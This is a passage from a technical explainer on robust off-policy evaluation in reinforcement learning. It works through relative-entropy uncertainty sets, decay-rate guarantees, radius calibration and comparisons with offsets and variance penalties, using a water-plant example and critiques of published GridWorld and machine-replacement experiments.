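(1/3) · I(0.2, p) + (1/15) · log(1/(1 − q)) ≤ r,

where I(0.2, p) compares an observed clogging frequency of 0.2 with a true rate of p. For r = 0.02 per recorded day, the worst model has a clogging rate of one third and replacements that fail 7.8% of the time, although none failed in the log. The bound is 0.734, about 0.1 below the plug-in estimate. If the plant knew for certain that replacements always work, it could remove q from the problem, which would raise the bound to 0.736.

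(The theorems assume that both policies give every action some chance in every state, and the plant's policies do not. The calculation still works here because the log covers every action that the evaluation policy uses.)

### Why the bound decays at the promised rate

The proof that disappointment decays at rate r has two steps. Let F* be the table of the true model.

1. If D(F̂, F*) ≤ r, the true model is in the set. The lowest value in the set is then at most the true value, so the bound holds. Disappointment is possible only if D(F̂, F*) is greater than r.
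2. As in Sanov's theorem, each table has a probability of roughly exp(−T · D(F̂, F*)), and there are too few possible tables for their sum to change the rate. The probability of disappointment therefore decays at a rate of at least r.

The second step relies on a large-deviations principle for the table. The classical version for Markov chains assumes that every state can directly follow every other. Li and colleagues had to remove this assumption because real systems have impossible transitions. They assume only that the system can eventually get from any state and action to any other. They also use the fact that the choice of action depends only on the current state.

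### Why no higher bound has the same rate

Li and colleagues show by contradiction that if another bound also has a decay rate of at least r under every model, it cannot be higher than L_r for any table.

1. Take the worst model in the set around F₀. Its value is L_r(F₀), which is below the rival bound.
2. Change this model slightly so that its conditional relative entropy from F₀ is strictly less than r. If the change is small enough, its value is still below the rival bound at F₀.
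3. Suppose the changed model is the truth. The rival bound then disappoints if the record produces F₀. It also disappoints for all tables close enough to F₀, because the theorem covers only bounds that cannot drop suddenly when the table changes a little.
4. By the large-deviations principle, the probability of a table close to F₀ decays more slowly than exp(−rT). The rival bound therefore does not have the promised rate under this model.

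Suppose a rival bound is 0.76 for the table from the plant's log, instead of 0.734. If the true clogging rate were one third and replacements always worked, immediate replacement would be worth 0.75, so the rival bound would be too high. Under that model, the probability of logs like this one decays at a rate of 0.0146 per day, slower than the required 0.02.

This argument requires F₀ to be a table that some allowed model could have in the long run. Li and colleagues extend the result to the remaining tables, such as those that lack some action, by approximating them with tables of this kind. Their result is stronger than Sutter and colleagues' in one respect, because L_r is at least as high as its rivals for every table and every T, not just in the limit.

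### Learned policies

As with independent data, the guaranteed rate also applies when the analyst chooses a policy after seeing the record, even from infinitely many policies. The set of models does not depend on the evaluation policy, so the bounds for all policies hold at once whenever the set contains the true model.

Li and colleagues choose the policy with the highest robust bound among all policies that give every action a probability of at least ε, a small number fixed in advance. They compare this method with any other method that assigns a bound to each policy, picks the policy with the highest bound, and has decay rate r for the policy it picks. For every table, the robust method gives a bound at least as high as the other method's.

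Their two-line proof has a gap as written. They argue that the rival's bound for its chosen policy is at most the robust bound for that policy, which is at most the highest robust bound. The first inequality relies on the theorem for a fixed policy, which assumes that the rival's bound for that policy has the right rate whether or not the rival picks it. But their definition of a rival requires the rate only for the policy it picks.

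The result is still correct. Suppose the rival's reported bound is too high at some table. Then for each policy, there is a model under which that policy and all similar ones are worth less than the bound. Finitely many of these groups cover all policies, so as T grows, the rival must repeatedly choose policies from at least one group at tables near the original. Under that group's model, the rival's disappointment probability decays too slowly. Van Parys and colleagues handle the same difficulty in the independent case by starting from a dataset at which the rival's choice changes continuously.

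### The highest bound and the best policy

These theorems are about the reported bound, and a method that gives the highest bound can still choose a worse policy. Suppose the plant also has the option of never replacing the filter, which earns 0.8 a day in the long run. Rewards for running the filter are never lower than 0.8, so the robust bound for this policy is 0.8 whatever r is. For r = 0.02, immediate replacement has a robust bound of 0.734. The robust method therefore chooses never to replace the filter, even though immediate replacement is worth 0.833.

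More data will not change this choice if the proportions in the log stay the same. The robust method selects the policy of never replacing the filter for any r above about 0.0023, because the set then includes clogging rates above 0.25, at which replacement is no longer worthwhile. If r shrinks to zero as the log grows, the robust bounds converge to the true values and the method eventually selects immediate replacement, but the fixed exponential rate no longer holds. In a machine-replacement experiment by Li and colleagues, where the radius shrank, a plug-in method still found the best policy most often on records of more than about 400 steps.

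Optimality also applies only to bounds that depend on the observed table alone, and not separately on T. The theorem doesn't exclude using a radius slightly smaller than r that approaches r as T grows, which would give a slightly higher bound at every T with the same decay rate. For independent data, the results of Bennouna and Van Parys imply that any such advantage disappears in large samples.

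The other conditions are also restrictive. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the next state may depend only on the current state and action. The behaviour policy must stay the same throughout the record and must sometimes take each action in every state. Many real problems have continuous states, such as positions and temperatures. An analyst can divide these into categories, but the categories may not capture everything that affects the next state.

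### The price in computation

With independent data, the optimal bound is easy to compute. The value is a linear function of the outcome probabilities and the set of models is convex, so any local minimum is the true minimum. Li and colleagues' problem is harder because the long-run reward is not a convex function of the transition probabilities. Although their set of transition probabilities is also convex, a search can get stuck at a local minimum that is not the true minimum.

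The usual way to find a worst case in such a system is dynamic programming, which finds the worst transition probabilities for one state at a time. This is valid if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the opponent's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in other states. The relative-entropy set is not rectangular because a single limit on relative entropy applies to all states together. The more the opponent at the plant raises the clogging rate, the less it can raise the probability of failed replacements.

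Ignoring this connection makes the bound too cautious. Suppose the opponent could use the full budget of 0.02 on the clogging rate and another 0.02 on replacements. The worst model would then have a clogging rate of 0.359 and replacements that fail 26% of the time. The bound would drop from 0.734 to 0.674 without improving the guaranteed rate.

*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) describes how much harder the problem is when the uncertainty set is not rectangular. For rectangular sets with a suitable shape, an algorithm can find the best robust policy in polynomial time. For general non-rectangular sets with flat sides, a theorem by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem shows that even evaluating a single fixed policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists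 doubt. The theorem does not strictly apply to the relative-entropy set, which has curved sides, but it shows that the problem can be hard even when the set is convex.

Li and colleagues search for the worst model for a given policy using a randomised method called projected Langevin dynamics. Each step changes the transition probabilities in the direction that lowers the policy's value fastest, adds random noise and, if the result lies outside the uncertainty set, moves it to the nearest point inside. The noise lets the search escape local minima. With enough steps, the average value it finds comes arbitrarily close to the true minimum, but the number of steps in the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters.

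A second algorithm, an actor-critic method, uses this search to improve the policy. In each round, the critic looks for the worst model for the current policy, and the actor then changes the policy slightly to earn more reward under that model. If the critic is accurate enough, the average error after K rounds shrinks at least as fast as K^(−1/4). Halving the guaranteed error can therefore take 16 times as many rounds.

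An incomplete search makes the reported bound less safe. Every model the search visits is in the set, so its value is at least the true minimum. If the search stops early, the reported number may be above L_r, and the proof of the decay rate no longer applies to it. For the plant, searching over only the clogging rate would give 0.736 instead of 0.734. This difference is harmless, but it could be much greater in a large problem. Li and colleagues suspect that their search gave poor results in the machine-replacement experiment when the uncertainty set was large.

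If the average error of the search is at most δ, its error exceeds 20δ at most 5% of the time, so the analyst could subtract 20δ as a precaution. But the theorem does not specify the constants needed to calculate how many steps the search must take to achieve a given δ. Treating the states separately instead gives a bound that is lower than necessary but keeps the guarantee, provided that the computer solves the simpler problem exactly. For a large system, an analyst may therefore have to choose between a bound that is optimal in theory but hard to compute reliably and a more cautious one that a computer can calculate reliably.

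## How much data is needed before the exponential guarantee says anything?

A decay rate alone doesn't determine a sample size, because it leaves out the factor that multiplies the exponential. A failure probability of 0.1 × exp(−0.01T) drops below 5% after 70 observations, while one of 1,000 × exp(−0.01T) takes about 990. The factor may also grow with T, and the analyst then needs enough data for the exponential decay to outweigh that growth.

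### Three sample sizes for the same bound

Suppose each independent trial is either a success, worth 1, or a failure, worth 0. An analyst computes the relative-entropy bound for one fixed policy with r = 0.05 and wants the bound to fail at most 5% of the time. Three standard calculations give very different answers for how many trials this requires.

| Calculation | Failure probability | Trials needed for 5% | Guaranteed at that size? |
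|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | about Φ(−√(2rT)) | about 27 | no |
| Chernoff bound | at most exp(−rT) | 60 | yes |
| General counting factor, d = 2 | at most (T + 1)^d · exp(−rT) | 287 | yes |

Under the normal approximation, the bound lies √(2r) standard deviations below the estimate. This is nearly right with 27 trials and a true success rate of 0.5, and the bound fails 6.1% of the time. But if the true rate is 0.95, all 27 trials succeed with probability 25%, and the bound is then exp(−0.05) = 0.951, which is above the true rate.

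The Chernoff bound limits the probability that an observed frequency is too far from the true rate in one direction. It has no factor in front of the exponential and holds for every T and every true success rate. The 60 trials it requires can't be reduced without further assumptions, because with 59 trials and a true rate of 0.951, the bound fails 5.2% of the time. It is cautious for true rates near 0.5, where the failure rate at 60 trials is only 0.7%.

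The general factor comes from counting the possible tables of counts. If a trial has d possible outcomes, each count lies between 0 and T, so there are at most (T + 1)^d tables. Each table that puts the true model outside the uncertainty set has probability at most exp(−rT), and summing these probabilities gives the limit in the last row. The limit holds for any number of outcomes and for every policy at once, including one chosen from the same data.

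The count is larger than necessary for two outcomes. The number of successes determines the number of failures, so a factor of T + 1 is enough, which reduces the required number of trials from 287 to 162. Applying the Chernoff bound in both directions protects all policies with only 74 trials. No such shortcut is available here for more than two outcomes, and the general factor requires about 1,530 trials for ten outcomes and 19,900 for a hundred.

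### The guarantee for a single record

Li and colleagues prove a finite-sample version of their theorem for one unbroken record of states and actions. With S states and A actions, the disappointment probability is at most

exp( (SA)² log(T + 1) + log T + c − rT ).

The first term comes from counting again. The proof tabulates how often each state-action pair follows each other pair, which takes (SA)² counts.

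The number c corrects for the imaginary step from the last day of the record back to the first. It depends on the true model, which the analyst doesn't know. In the proof, c is the maximum of log(w/P), where w is the long-run share of days with some state-action pair and P is the probability of moving to that pair from another one. If a pair makes up 10% of days but follows some other pair with probability 0.1%, c is at least log 100, or 4.6. As P approaches zero, c grows without limit, so no single sample size is enough for every model. If some step is impossible in the true model, c is infinite. This is a real gap in the finite-sample argument, because the imaginary step can be an impossible one, and then the uncertainty set excludes the true model whatever r is.

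Even without c, the formula is extremely conservative. The water plant has two states and two actions, so (SA)² is 16. For its 300-day log and r = 0.02, the exponent is about 91, so the formula's limit on the failure probability is exp(91), far above 1. The limit falls to 5% only after about 7,760 days, or 21 years. Yet in 300-day logs with 100 clean days, the bound for immediate replacement fails about 0.03% of the time.

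The wait is much longer for a system with 25 states and 4 actions, such as a five-by-five grid on which an agent can try to move in four directions. There (SA)² is 10,000. With r = 0.01 and T = 2,000, the terms are

10,000 × 7.601 + 7.6 − 20 ≈ 76,000.

A probability can't exceed 1, so a limit of exp(76,000) is uninformative. The limit stays above 1 until T reaches about 16.6 million, then falls to 5% within about another 320 steps.

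In the theorem for learned policies, Li and colleagues write S²A instead of (SA)², which would reduce the data needed to about 3.8 million steps. But the last line of their proof has (SA)², as in the theorem for a fixed policy. The smaller number may be correct, since the table F̂ has only S²A entries and counting such tables directly might be enough, but the proof as written doesn't establish it. EPFL, the Swiss university where part of the work was done, lists only the first version of the paper, from March 2025, so its record contains no correction.

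A sharper count wouldn't make the guarantee practical either. If the analyst knew that each move on the grid leads to a neighbouring cell or, at the edges, sometimes leaves the agent in place, only 384 entries of the table could be above zero. A guarantee based on the same kind of count would still be empty until about half a million steps. An empty guarantee gives no information about how often the bound fails at that sample size, so it isn't evidence that the bound fails often.

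### A radius of 4.5/T

In their machine-replacement experiment, Li and colleagues set r = 4.5/T. They state this keeps the disappointment probability at about 1%, presumably because exp(−rT) then equals exp(−4.5), or 1.1%, at every T.

They cite their decay theorem for this, but the theorem is about a radius that stays fixed. It limits the failure probability to exp(−rT + o(T)), where o(T) stands for terms that grow more slowly than T. If r is fixed, rT eventually dwarfs those terms. If r = 4.5/T, rT is always 4.5, while the other terms may run to thousands. In the finite-sample formula, the exponent becomes

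(SA)² log(T + 1) + log T + c − 4.5,

which rises with T, so more data makes the guarantee weaker. The theory of Bennouna and Van Parys does allow shrinking radii, but it requires rT to grow without limit. The figure of 1.1% is a proven limit in the two-outcome example with a fixed policy, thanks to the Chernoff bound.

For a fixed policy in general, the normal approximation gives a different answer. With r = 4.5/T, the bound lies below the plug-in estimate by about

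σ√(2 × 4.5/T) = 3σ/√T,

or three standard errors. The failure probability is therefore about Φ(−3), or 0.13%, roughly an eighth of the stated 1%. This is a large-sample approximation and not a guarantee.

Choosing the policy on the same data can raise the failure rate, but not above the probability that the uncertainty set excludes the true model. In large samples, 2T times the relative entropy between the observed and true transition probabilities approximately follows a chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of k squared independent standard normal variables. Here k, called the degrees of freedom, is the number of free probabilities. A state and action with three possible next states contribute two, because the three probabilities add up to 1.

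With r = 4.5/T, the set misses the true model when this sum exceeds 9. The table gives the approximate probability of a miss and the radius that would reduce it to 5%.

| Free probabilities | Set misses the true model when r = 4.5/T | Radius for a 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 1.92/T |
| 2 | 1.1% | 3.00/T |
| 5 | 11% | 5.54/T |
| 10 | 53% | 9.15/T |
| 20 | 98% | 15.7/T |

With exactly two free probabilities, the chance that the set misses the true model is exp(−rT), so the 1.1% figure is correct for the whole set. With ten, the set misses the true model more than half the time. The grid has at least 284 free probabilities, so a set with this radius would almost never contain the true model.

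A learned policy's lower bound usually fails much less often than the set misses. The miss rate counts errors in any direction, while a policy's bound fails only when the errors make that policy look too good. Suppose ten equally good advertisements each have their own unknown click rate, giving ten free probabilities. The highest of the ten bounds fails only about 1.3% of the time in large samples. The failure rate could approach 53% only if, whatever direction the errors took, the analyst could choose an equally good policy whose estimate those errors inflated the most. If one policy is clearly best, then with enough data the analyst picks it or a very similar one almost every time, and the failure rate returns to about 0.13%.

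### Radii from the chi-square distribution

An analyst who wants a constant failure rate, instead of one that decays, needs a radius that shrinks like 1/T. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, work out its size for independent data. They measure distance with a family of divergences scaled to be about twice the relative entropy when two models are close. Converted to relative entropy, their radius for a one-sided bound with nominal level δ is

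r = z²/(2T),

where z is the number of standard errors that a normal variable exceeds with probability δ. For δ = 5%, z is 1.645 and r is 1.35/T.

The factor of two affects the failure rate. An analyst who applies Duchi and colleagues' limit of 2.71/T to relative entropy gets a failure rate of about 1% instead of 5%. The opposite mistake, using 1.35/T with their divergence, gives about 12%.

Unlike the normal formula, the method doesn't require the analyst to estimate a standard deviation separately. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that the resulting intervals are typically asymmetric. If 10 of 100 visitors click, the relative-entropy bounds, allowing 5% error on each side, are 0.058 and 0.156, while the normal formula gives 0.051 and 0.149.

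The formula of Duchi and colleagues needs no correction for selection if there is a single best policy. Their theorem is about the best policy's true value, but the learned policy's value usually approaches that value faster than the margin shrinks. If several policies tie for best, the limiting failure rate depends on the joint errors of all the tied policies, and Duchi and colleagues describe this rate as hard to evaluate.

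Lam takes a stricter approach in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016). As Van Parys and colleagues explain, the aim there is for the bounds of all decisions to hold at once with a chosen probability. Since a radius of r gives a margin of √(2rT) standard errors, this requires

r = q²/(2T),

where q is the multiplier that Chernozhukov and colleagues simulate. Their value of about 3.2 for eight social programmes corresponds to a radius of 5.1/T. Covering all eight independent errors with the chi-square distribution would take 7.75/T.

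Duchi and colleagues show that the chi-square calibration no longer gives the intended level if the analyst treats days as independent when one day affects the next. At the plant, for example, the variance of the observed share of clean mornings is 5.7 times what it would be for independent days, so a nominal 5% lower bound on the long-run share would fail about 24% of the time. Duchi and colleagues suggest dividing the record into consecutive blocks and using the variation between blocks to set the margin. The conditional relative entropy of Li and colleagues already allows for the dependence, so the formula z²/(2T) remains a reasonable large-sample choice for their bound.

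The dataset may need to be very large. Duchi and colleagues tested nominal 95% intervals for the best achievable expected cost in simulated decision problems, using 1,250 datasets of each size. The table shows how often the intervals missed the true value in three of those problems.

| Observations | Portfolio of 20 assets | Stocking several products | Risk with heavy-tailed losses |
|---|---|---|---|
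| 20 | 25% | 70% | 71% |
| 100 | 9% | 22% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 7% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 5% | 33% |
| 100,000 | not tested | not tested | 6% |

Ordinary normal intervals for the same three problems missed at most 14.4% of the time. These uncertainty sets probably did poorly with heavy tails because, like the one with the arguments swapped, they exclude outcomes missing from the data. Li and colleagues' set doesn't have this flaw, but these results give reason not to rely on a chi-square radius with a short record.

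### Choosing a radius for a target level

The right radius depends on what the guarantee has to cover. The table lists rT, so dividing an entry by the number of observations, T, gives the radius r.

| Target failure rate | One fixed policy, approximate | All policies, ten free probabilities, approximate | One fixed policy, two outcomes, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.35 | 9.15 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 2.71 | 11.6 | 4.61 |
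| 0.1% | 4.77 | 14.8 | 6.91 |

An analyst with plenty of data can use the first column of values for a policy fixed in advance, or for one learned from separate data if T counts only the held-out observations. For the plant's 300-day log and a 5% target, the radius is 1.35/300 = 0.0045. This gives a bound of 0.787 for immediate replacement, compared with 0.734 for the radius of 0.02. The bound fails in 4.7% of logs with 100 clean days.

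If the analyst chose the policy on the same data, q²/(2T) is the better choice when the analyst can simulate q. When the analyst cannot, the chi-square value for all free probabilities is safer but may be much too cautious. Both are approximations. Solving the finite-sample formula for r would give a proven limit at the actual sample size, but on the grid with T = 2,000 the radius would be about 38 even without c, and the bound would be close to the lowest possible reward. If the episodes are independent and the behaviour policy is known, a betting bound on held-out episodes also gives such a limit, without counting tables.

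## What changes when caution comes from an offset, a variance penalty or a radius?

An analyst can lower an estimate by subtracting a constant offset c, subtracting a variance penalty of k estimated standard errors, or taking the worst case over all models within radius r of the data. A large enough c, k or r usually makes failures rare. But the three methods can lead to different policies, and a setting that works in one environment may not work in another.

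### Two policies and three bounds

Suppose a log contains 100 independent trials of each of two policies. Policy A earned a reward of 1 on 60 trials and 0 on the other 40. Policy B earned 0.6 on 50 trials and 0.5 on the other 50, and no other reward is possible. The standard errors of the mean reward are 0.049 for A and 0.005 for B.

| | Estimate | Minus an offset of 0.1 | Minus two standard errors | Worst case, r = 0.02 |
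|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| Policy B | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.540 | 0.540 |

A's estimate is 0.05 higher than B's, which is about one standard error of the difference, so A's lead could easily be luck. All three methods lower A's estimate by about 0.1. The offset lowers B's by the same amount, so A stays ahead, as with any common offset. The variance penalty and the radius lower B's by only 0.01, which puts B ahead.

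A common offset therefore changes the values the analyst reports but not which policy the analyst picks. It can still affect whether the analyst deploys either candidate. If the current policy is known to earn 0.52, the analyst would reject both candidates under the offset but approve B under the other two methods.

The variance penalty and the radius can also rank policies differently. Suppose a third policy earned exactly 0.56 in all 100 trials, but an occasional loss of 5 can't be ruled out. Its observed variance is zero, so its penalty is zero and it ranks first at 0.56. The set with radius 0.02 includes a model in which the policy loses 5 with probability 2%, so its worst-case expected value is 0.45 and it ranks last.

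Chernozhukov and colleagues describe the choice of k geometrically. They plot each policy's estimate against its standard error, so policies with the same penalised estimate lie on a line of slope k. The method picks the policy on the highest such line. As k increases, the lines become steeper and the choice shifts from policies with high estimates towards those with small standard errors. In the example, the choice switches from A to B when k passes 1.14.

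Some reasonable compromises between A and B do not rank first at any value of k. One example is a policy with an estimate of 0.57 and a standard error of 0.03, which would have a higher estimate than B and a smaller standard error than A.

If every policy has the same standard error, the penalty is a common offset. *Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* (Zhang, Zhai and Zanette, 2024) gives an extreme example with 10,000 actions and one recorded reward for each. Half of the actions are good, with rewards spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The other half are bad, with normally distributed rewards that have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. An analyst who knows only that no standard deviation exceeds 0.5 has to subtract about 2.5 from every reward for all the bounds to hold with 90% probability. The action with the highest recorded reward therefore also has the highest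 bound. This method picks a bad action more than 99% of the time, because good actions never have rewards above 1.5 and at least one of the 5,000 bad actions almost certainly has a recorded reward above that.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy choosing among all the actions at random is much easier to evaluate, because the errors average out. Its true value is 0.5, and its 90% lower bound is about 0.488. Their algorithm starts from such a reference policy and looks for improvements within a set radius of it. This radius limits how far the policy may move, rather than how far the model may move, so a larger radius means less caution. At a radius of zero the algorithm keeps the reference policy, and with no limit it picks the action with the highest recorded reward.

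### What each setting controls

| Setting | What it fixes | What the analyst must know to choose it | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset c | The distance below the estimate | How large the estimation error is in this environment | None |
| Multiple k | The distance in standard errors | That the error is roughly normal and the log shows its spread | Favours precisely estimated policies |
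| Radius r | How improbable the data may be under a model in the set | The form of the process, the possible outcomes and the amount of data | Favours policies whose value changes little within the set |

The offset c is easy to explain because it has the same units as the reward, but it doesn't by itself determine how often the bound fails. The multiple k in the variance penalty corresponds directly to a failure rate if the normal approximation is good. A fixed radius r sets how fast the failure probability decays as the amount of data grows, so converting r to a failure probability requires knowing the amount of data.

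The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) choose the radius r so that the set contains the true model with probability 1 − δ, which is safe but can be much stricter than necessary. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (Van Parys and Zwart, 2025) observes that if rewards vary continuously, a relative-entropy set never contains the true model, however large the radius. The true model gives probability zero to the exact values in the log, so its distance from the data is infinite. The lower bound can still hold with high probability, because some other model in the set may have a lower value than the true model.

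The kind of distance also matters. Optimal-transport distance, often called Wasserstein distance, measures how far the observed values must move to turn one distribution into another. If the analyst measures it directly between rewards that can't be negative, the worst case is the average minus the radius, or zero if that difference is negative. The radius is then equivalent to an offset, and Van Parys and Zwart find that the two fail at exactly the same rate.

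### One offset in two environments

When errors are normal, the decay rate for an offset c is c²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of a single observation. An offset of 0.1 therefore gives a much slower decay in a noisy environment than in a quiet one.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate with an offset of 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Failure probability at T = 100 | 16% | below 10⁻²² |
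| Offset needed for a decay rate of 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The offset reaches a failure probability of one in a million after 23 observations in the quiet environment and about 2,260 in the noisy one. A relative-entropy radius of 0.005 would adjust to the noise automatically, lowering the estimate by about 0.01 in the quiet environment and 0.1 in the noisy one.

Suppose an analyst uses a simulator to find the offset that fails 5% of the time with 100 observations. If σ is 0.1 in the simulator, that offset is 0.016. If σ is 1 in the real environment, the same offset fails 43% of the time, hardly better than no offset. An offset tuned for σ = 1 is safe when σ is really 0.1, but at 0.164 it is ten times larger than necessary.

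σ depends on the behaviour policy that produced the record as well as on the environment, so a perfect simulator of the environment isn't enough to determine it. At the water plant, the old policy replaced a clogged filter with probability 1/10, and the weighted return of a three-day trial had a standard deviation of 1.2. If the old policy had replaced it with probability 1/100, the standard deviation would be 4.0. The filter, the new policy and its true value would be the same, but the decay rate for a small offset would be about one-eleventh as large.

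A multiple of the standard error adjusts to such changes, provided that the log contains enough replacements to reveal the spread.

### Rare large rewards

Van Parys and Zwart compare the methods on rewards that are never negative but occasionally enormous. Importance-weighted returns often look like this.

Suppose a trial almost always earns 1, but one trial in 10,000 earns 101, so the true value is 1.01. Most logs of 100 trials contain only ones, but about 1% contain a single 101. Here are the three bounds for both kinds of log, with zero as the lowest possible reward.

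| Log of 100 trials | Minus an offset of 0.1 | Minus two standard errors | Worst case, r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trial earned 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| One trial earned 101 | 1.90 | 0.01 | 1.05 |

When the log contains the large reward, the offset gives a bound that is 0.89 too high. The variance penalty instead lowers the bound to almost zero, because the large reward raises the average by 1 and the standard error by almost as much, and the analyst subtracts two standard errors. The relative-entropy bound changes much less, because its set includes models in which such a reward is extremely rare, but it is still slightly too high.

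Van Parys and Zwart prove that these are general patterns. With heavy tails, an offset's failure probability doesn't decay exponentially, since a single huge observation can make it fail. They simulate rewards that exceed x with probability x⁻³, for x > 1, and compare an offset of 0.096 with a relative-entropy radius of 0.011. In the long run both bounds are the same distance below the true mean of 1.5. Ten times as much data makes the offset's failures only about a hundred times rarer, and at 10,000 observations their formula gives it a failure probability of about one in 90,000. For the radius, exp(−rT) at the same sample size is exp(−110), or less than 10⁻⁴⁷.

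The variance penalty achieves its intended failure rate here if the radius-like quantity k²/(2T) shrinks to zero while k grows, but its estimate is too low too often. For a version whose failure probability should fall like exp(−√T/10), the probability of being more than 0.3 below the true mean falls no faster than about T^(−1.25). With the relative-entropy bound, this probability falls exponentially, at the same rate as for the plain average. For rewards with an upper limit, the penalty and a shrinking radius become equivalent in large samples, so this difference matters most when single observations can be extremely large.

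Van Parys and Zwart also prove a limit for every sample size. For independent rewards that are never negative, the relative-entropy bound on one fixed policy fails with probability at most

( e·rT·log T + e² ) · exp(−rT)

whenever rT is greater than 1. Unlike the counting formulas, this doesn't depend on how many outcomes are possible. With 1,000 observations, a guaranteed failure rate of 5% requires rT to be about 8.1, compared with 3.0 for trials with only two outcomes. An analyst could apply it to the weighted returns of independent episodes without knowing the largest possible weight.

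### Trade-off curves

Comparing methods at a single setting is unfair because one may be more cautious than the others. A trade-off curve compares them at all levels of caution. Drawing the curve requires an environment where the true value V is known, usually a simulator.

1. Generate many datasets of the same size under the behaviour policy.
2. Choose a setting, such as c = 0.1, and compute the lower bound L from every dataset.
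3. Plot one point, with the share of datasets in which V < L on the horizontal axis and the average L on the vertical axis.
4. Repeat with other settings, using the same datasets, and then with other methods.

On a plot of average bound against failure rate, more caution moves a point down and to the left, since it lowers both. One method dominates another if its average bound is at least as high at every failure rate the analyst might accept, and higher at some.

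Such a curve can hide the main weakness of an offset, which is that the right size depends on the environment. Suppose the plant has 100 recorded clean days, a true clogging rate of 0.2 and replacements that always work. Subtracting 0.052 from the plug-in estimate and using a relative-entropy radius of 0.017 per clean day both give bounds that fail in 2.5% of datasets and average 0.78. The points coincide because whoever draws the curve knows the environment and can pick the offset to suit it. The radius shows its advantage only when the analyst has to choose a setting without knowing the environment. One could test for this by fixing the settings, changing the environment and measuring how far the points move.

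### The GridWorld experiment

Li and colleagues draw trade-off curves for GridWorld, a standard test problem in which an agent moves around a five-by-five grid. The agent earns 0 in the top left cell, −5 in the bottom right cell and −1.5 in the other 23. It tries to move up, down, left or right, and reaches the neighbouring cell in that direction with probability 0.7 and each other neighbouring cell with probability 0.1. Otherwise it stays where it is.

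The evaluation policy picks each direction with probability 25%. The behaviour policy picks the four directions, in the order listed, with probabilities of about 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.09%. A single step to the right therefore has an importance weight of 278.

For records of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps, Li and colleagues generated 20 trajectories each and tried ten settings of three methods.

| Method | Setting | Values tested | Needs the behaviour policy? |
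|---|---|---|---|
| Relative-entropy set | Radius | From 0.01 down to almost 0, at every length | No |
| Optimal-transport set | Radius | From 2.5 down to 0.97, at 2,000 steps | Yes |
| Importance sampling | Offset | 0.2 to 0.02 at 500 steps, 0.15 to 0.051 at 1,000, 0.15 to 0.006 at 2,000 | Yes |

The optimal-transport method comes from *Reliable Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2024). The importance-sampling method reweights state frequencies instead of whole trajectories, which keeps the variance lower. Li and colleagues report that their relative-entropy method predicts the highest reward of the three for any limit on the disappointment probability.

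Li and colleagues define disappointment inconsistently. In the theory, a policy disappoints when its true value is below the estimate, but in the experiment, the empirical disappointment is the share of trajectories in which the estimate is below the true value. The second definition is almost certainly a slip, because under it, raising every estimate would both lower the disappointment and increase the predicted reward, so there would be no trade-off to plot. The empirical disappointment is best read as the share of trajectories in which the true value is below the estimate, as in the theory.

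The ranking of the methods at equal failure rates doesn't depend on which definition of the rate is used. Switching definitions turns 10% into 90% for every method, so rates that were equal stay equal. The definition does matter for judging whether the methods were tested at acceptable failure rates.

These figures, calculated from the set-up, help to interpret the result. Under the evaluation policy, the agent spends equal time in all 25 cells, so the true value is exactly −1.58. Under the behaviour policy, it spends about three quarters of its time in the top row, and the average reward is about −1.25. In 2,000 steps it visits the bad corner about once and chooses to go right about twice. In 64% of the 500-step records it never chooses to go right.

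The records therefore contain almost no data on an action that the new policy takes a quarter of the time. The relative-entropy set does not restrict the effect of an unrecorded action, so the worst model could send the agent straight to the bad corner whenever it tries to go right. The value under such a model is about −2.4 or lower, whatever the radius. A complete search for the worst case should then almost never produce a bound above −1.58, and changing the radius would hardly affect the failure rate. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the radius as a way to tune the disappointment probability. Their code may have filled in the missing actions, or the search may have stopped far from the minimum, but they mention neither in their description of the experiment.

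The comparison also changes both the estimator and the source of caution. The relative-entropy method uses a fitted model and a radius, while the offset is subtracted from an importance-sampling estimate, so some or all of the advantage could come from the model. Subtracting an offset from a model-based estimate would separate the two explanations. The experiment doesn't include that method, which did just as well as the radius in the plant example.

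In the radius's favour, Li and colleagues used the same ten radii for all three record lengths but changed the range of offsets each time. With only 20 trajectories per length, each one changes the measured failure rate by five percentage points, so small differences between the curves mean little. The experiment shows that the method can compete without knowing the behaviour policy, but it is weak evidence that the theoretical advantage of the relative-entropy bound matters at these sample sizes.

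### What caution costs

A trade-off curve for a fixed policy measures how high the reported bounds are. For learned policies, the chosen policy's true performance also matters, and Li and colleagues test this on a machine-replacement problem. The machine has eight operating states and two repair states, and in each state the operator can repair it or do nothing. The worst operating state costs 20 per period, the repair states cost 2 and 10, and the others cost nothing. The behaviour policy chooses the two actions with equal probability.

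They compare their robust policy with a plug-in policy and with a robust policy that treats each state and action separately. Both robust methods use a radius of 4.5/T, which keeps the margin near three standard errors as the record grows. For each record length, they repeat the experiment 100 times and count how often each method finds the policy with the highest true return.

With up to about 400 steps of data, the policy of Li and colleagues wins most often, and the other robust policy does about equally well on the shortest records. With more data, the plug-in policy wins most often. These results hardly change when the two competing methods receive independent samples instead of a single trajectory.

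A likely explanation is that in a short record some bad policies look good by chance, and caution screens many of them out. In a longer record bad policies rarely look good, but the robust method still avoids policies whose estimates are less certain, including some that are better. The coin-tossing behaviour policy also covers both actions equally well in every state. If the record covered some actions poorly, caution would probably still help in longer records.

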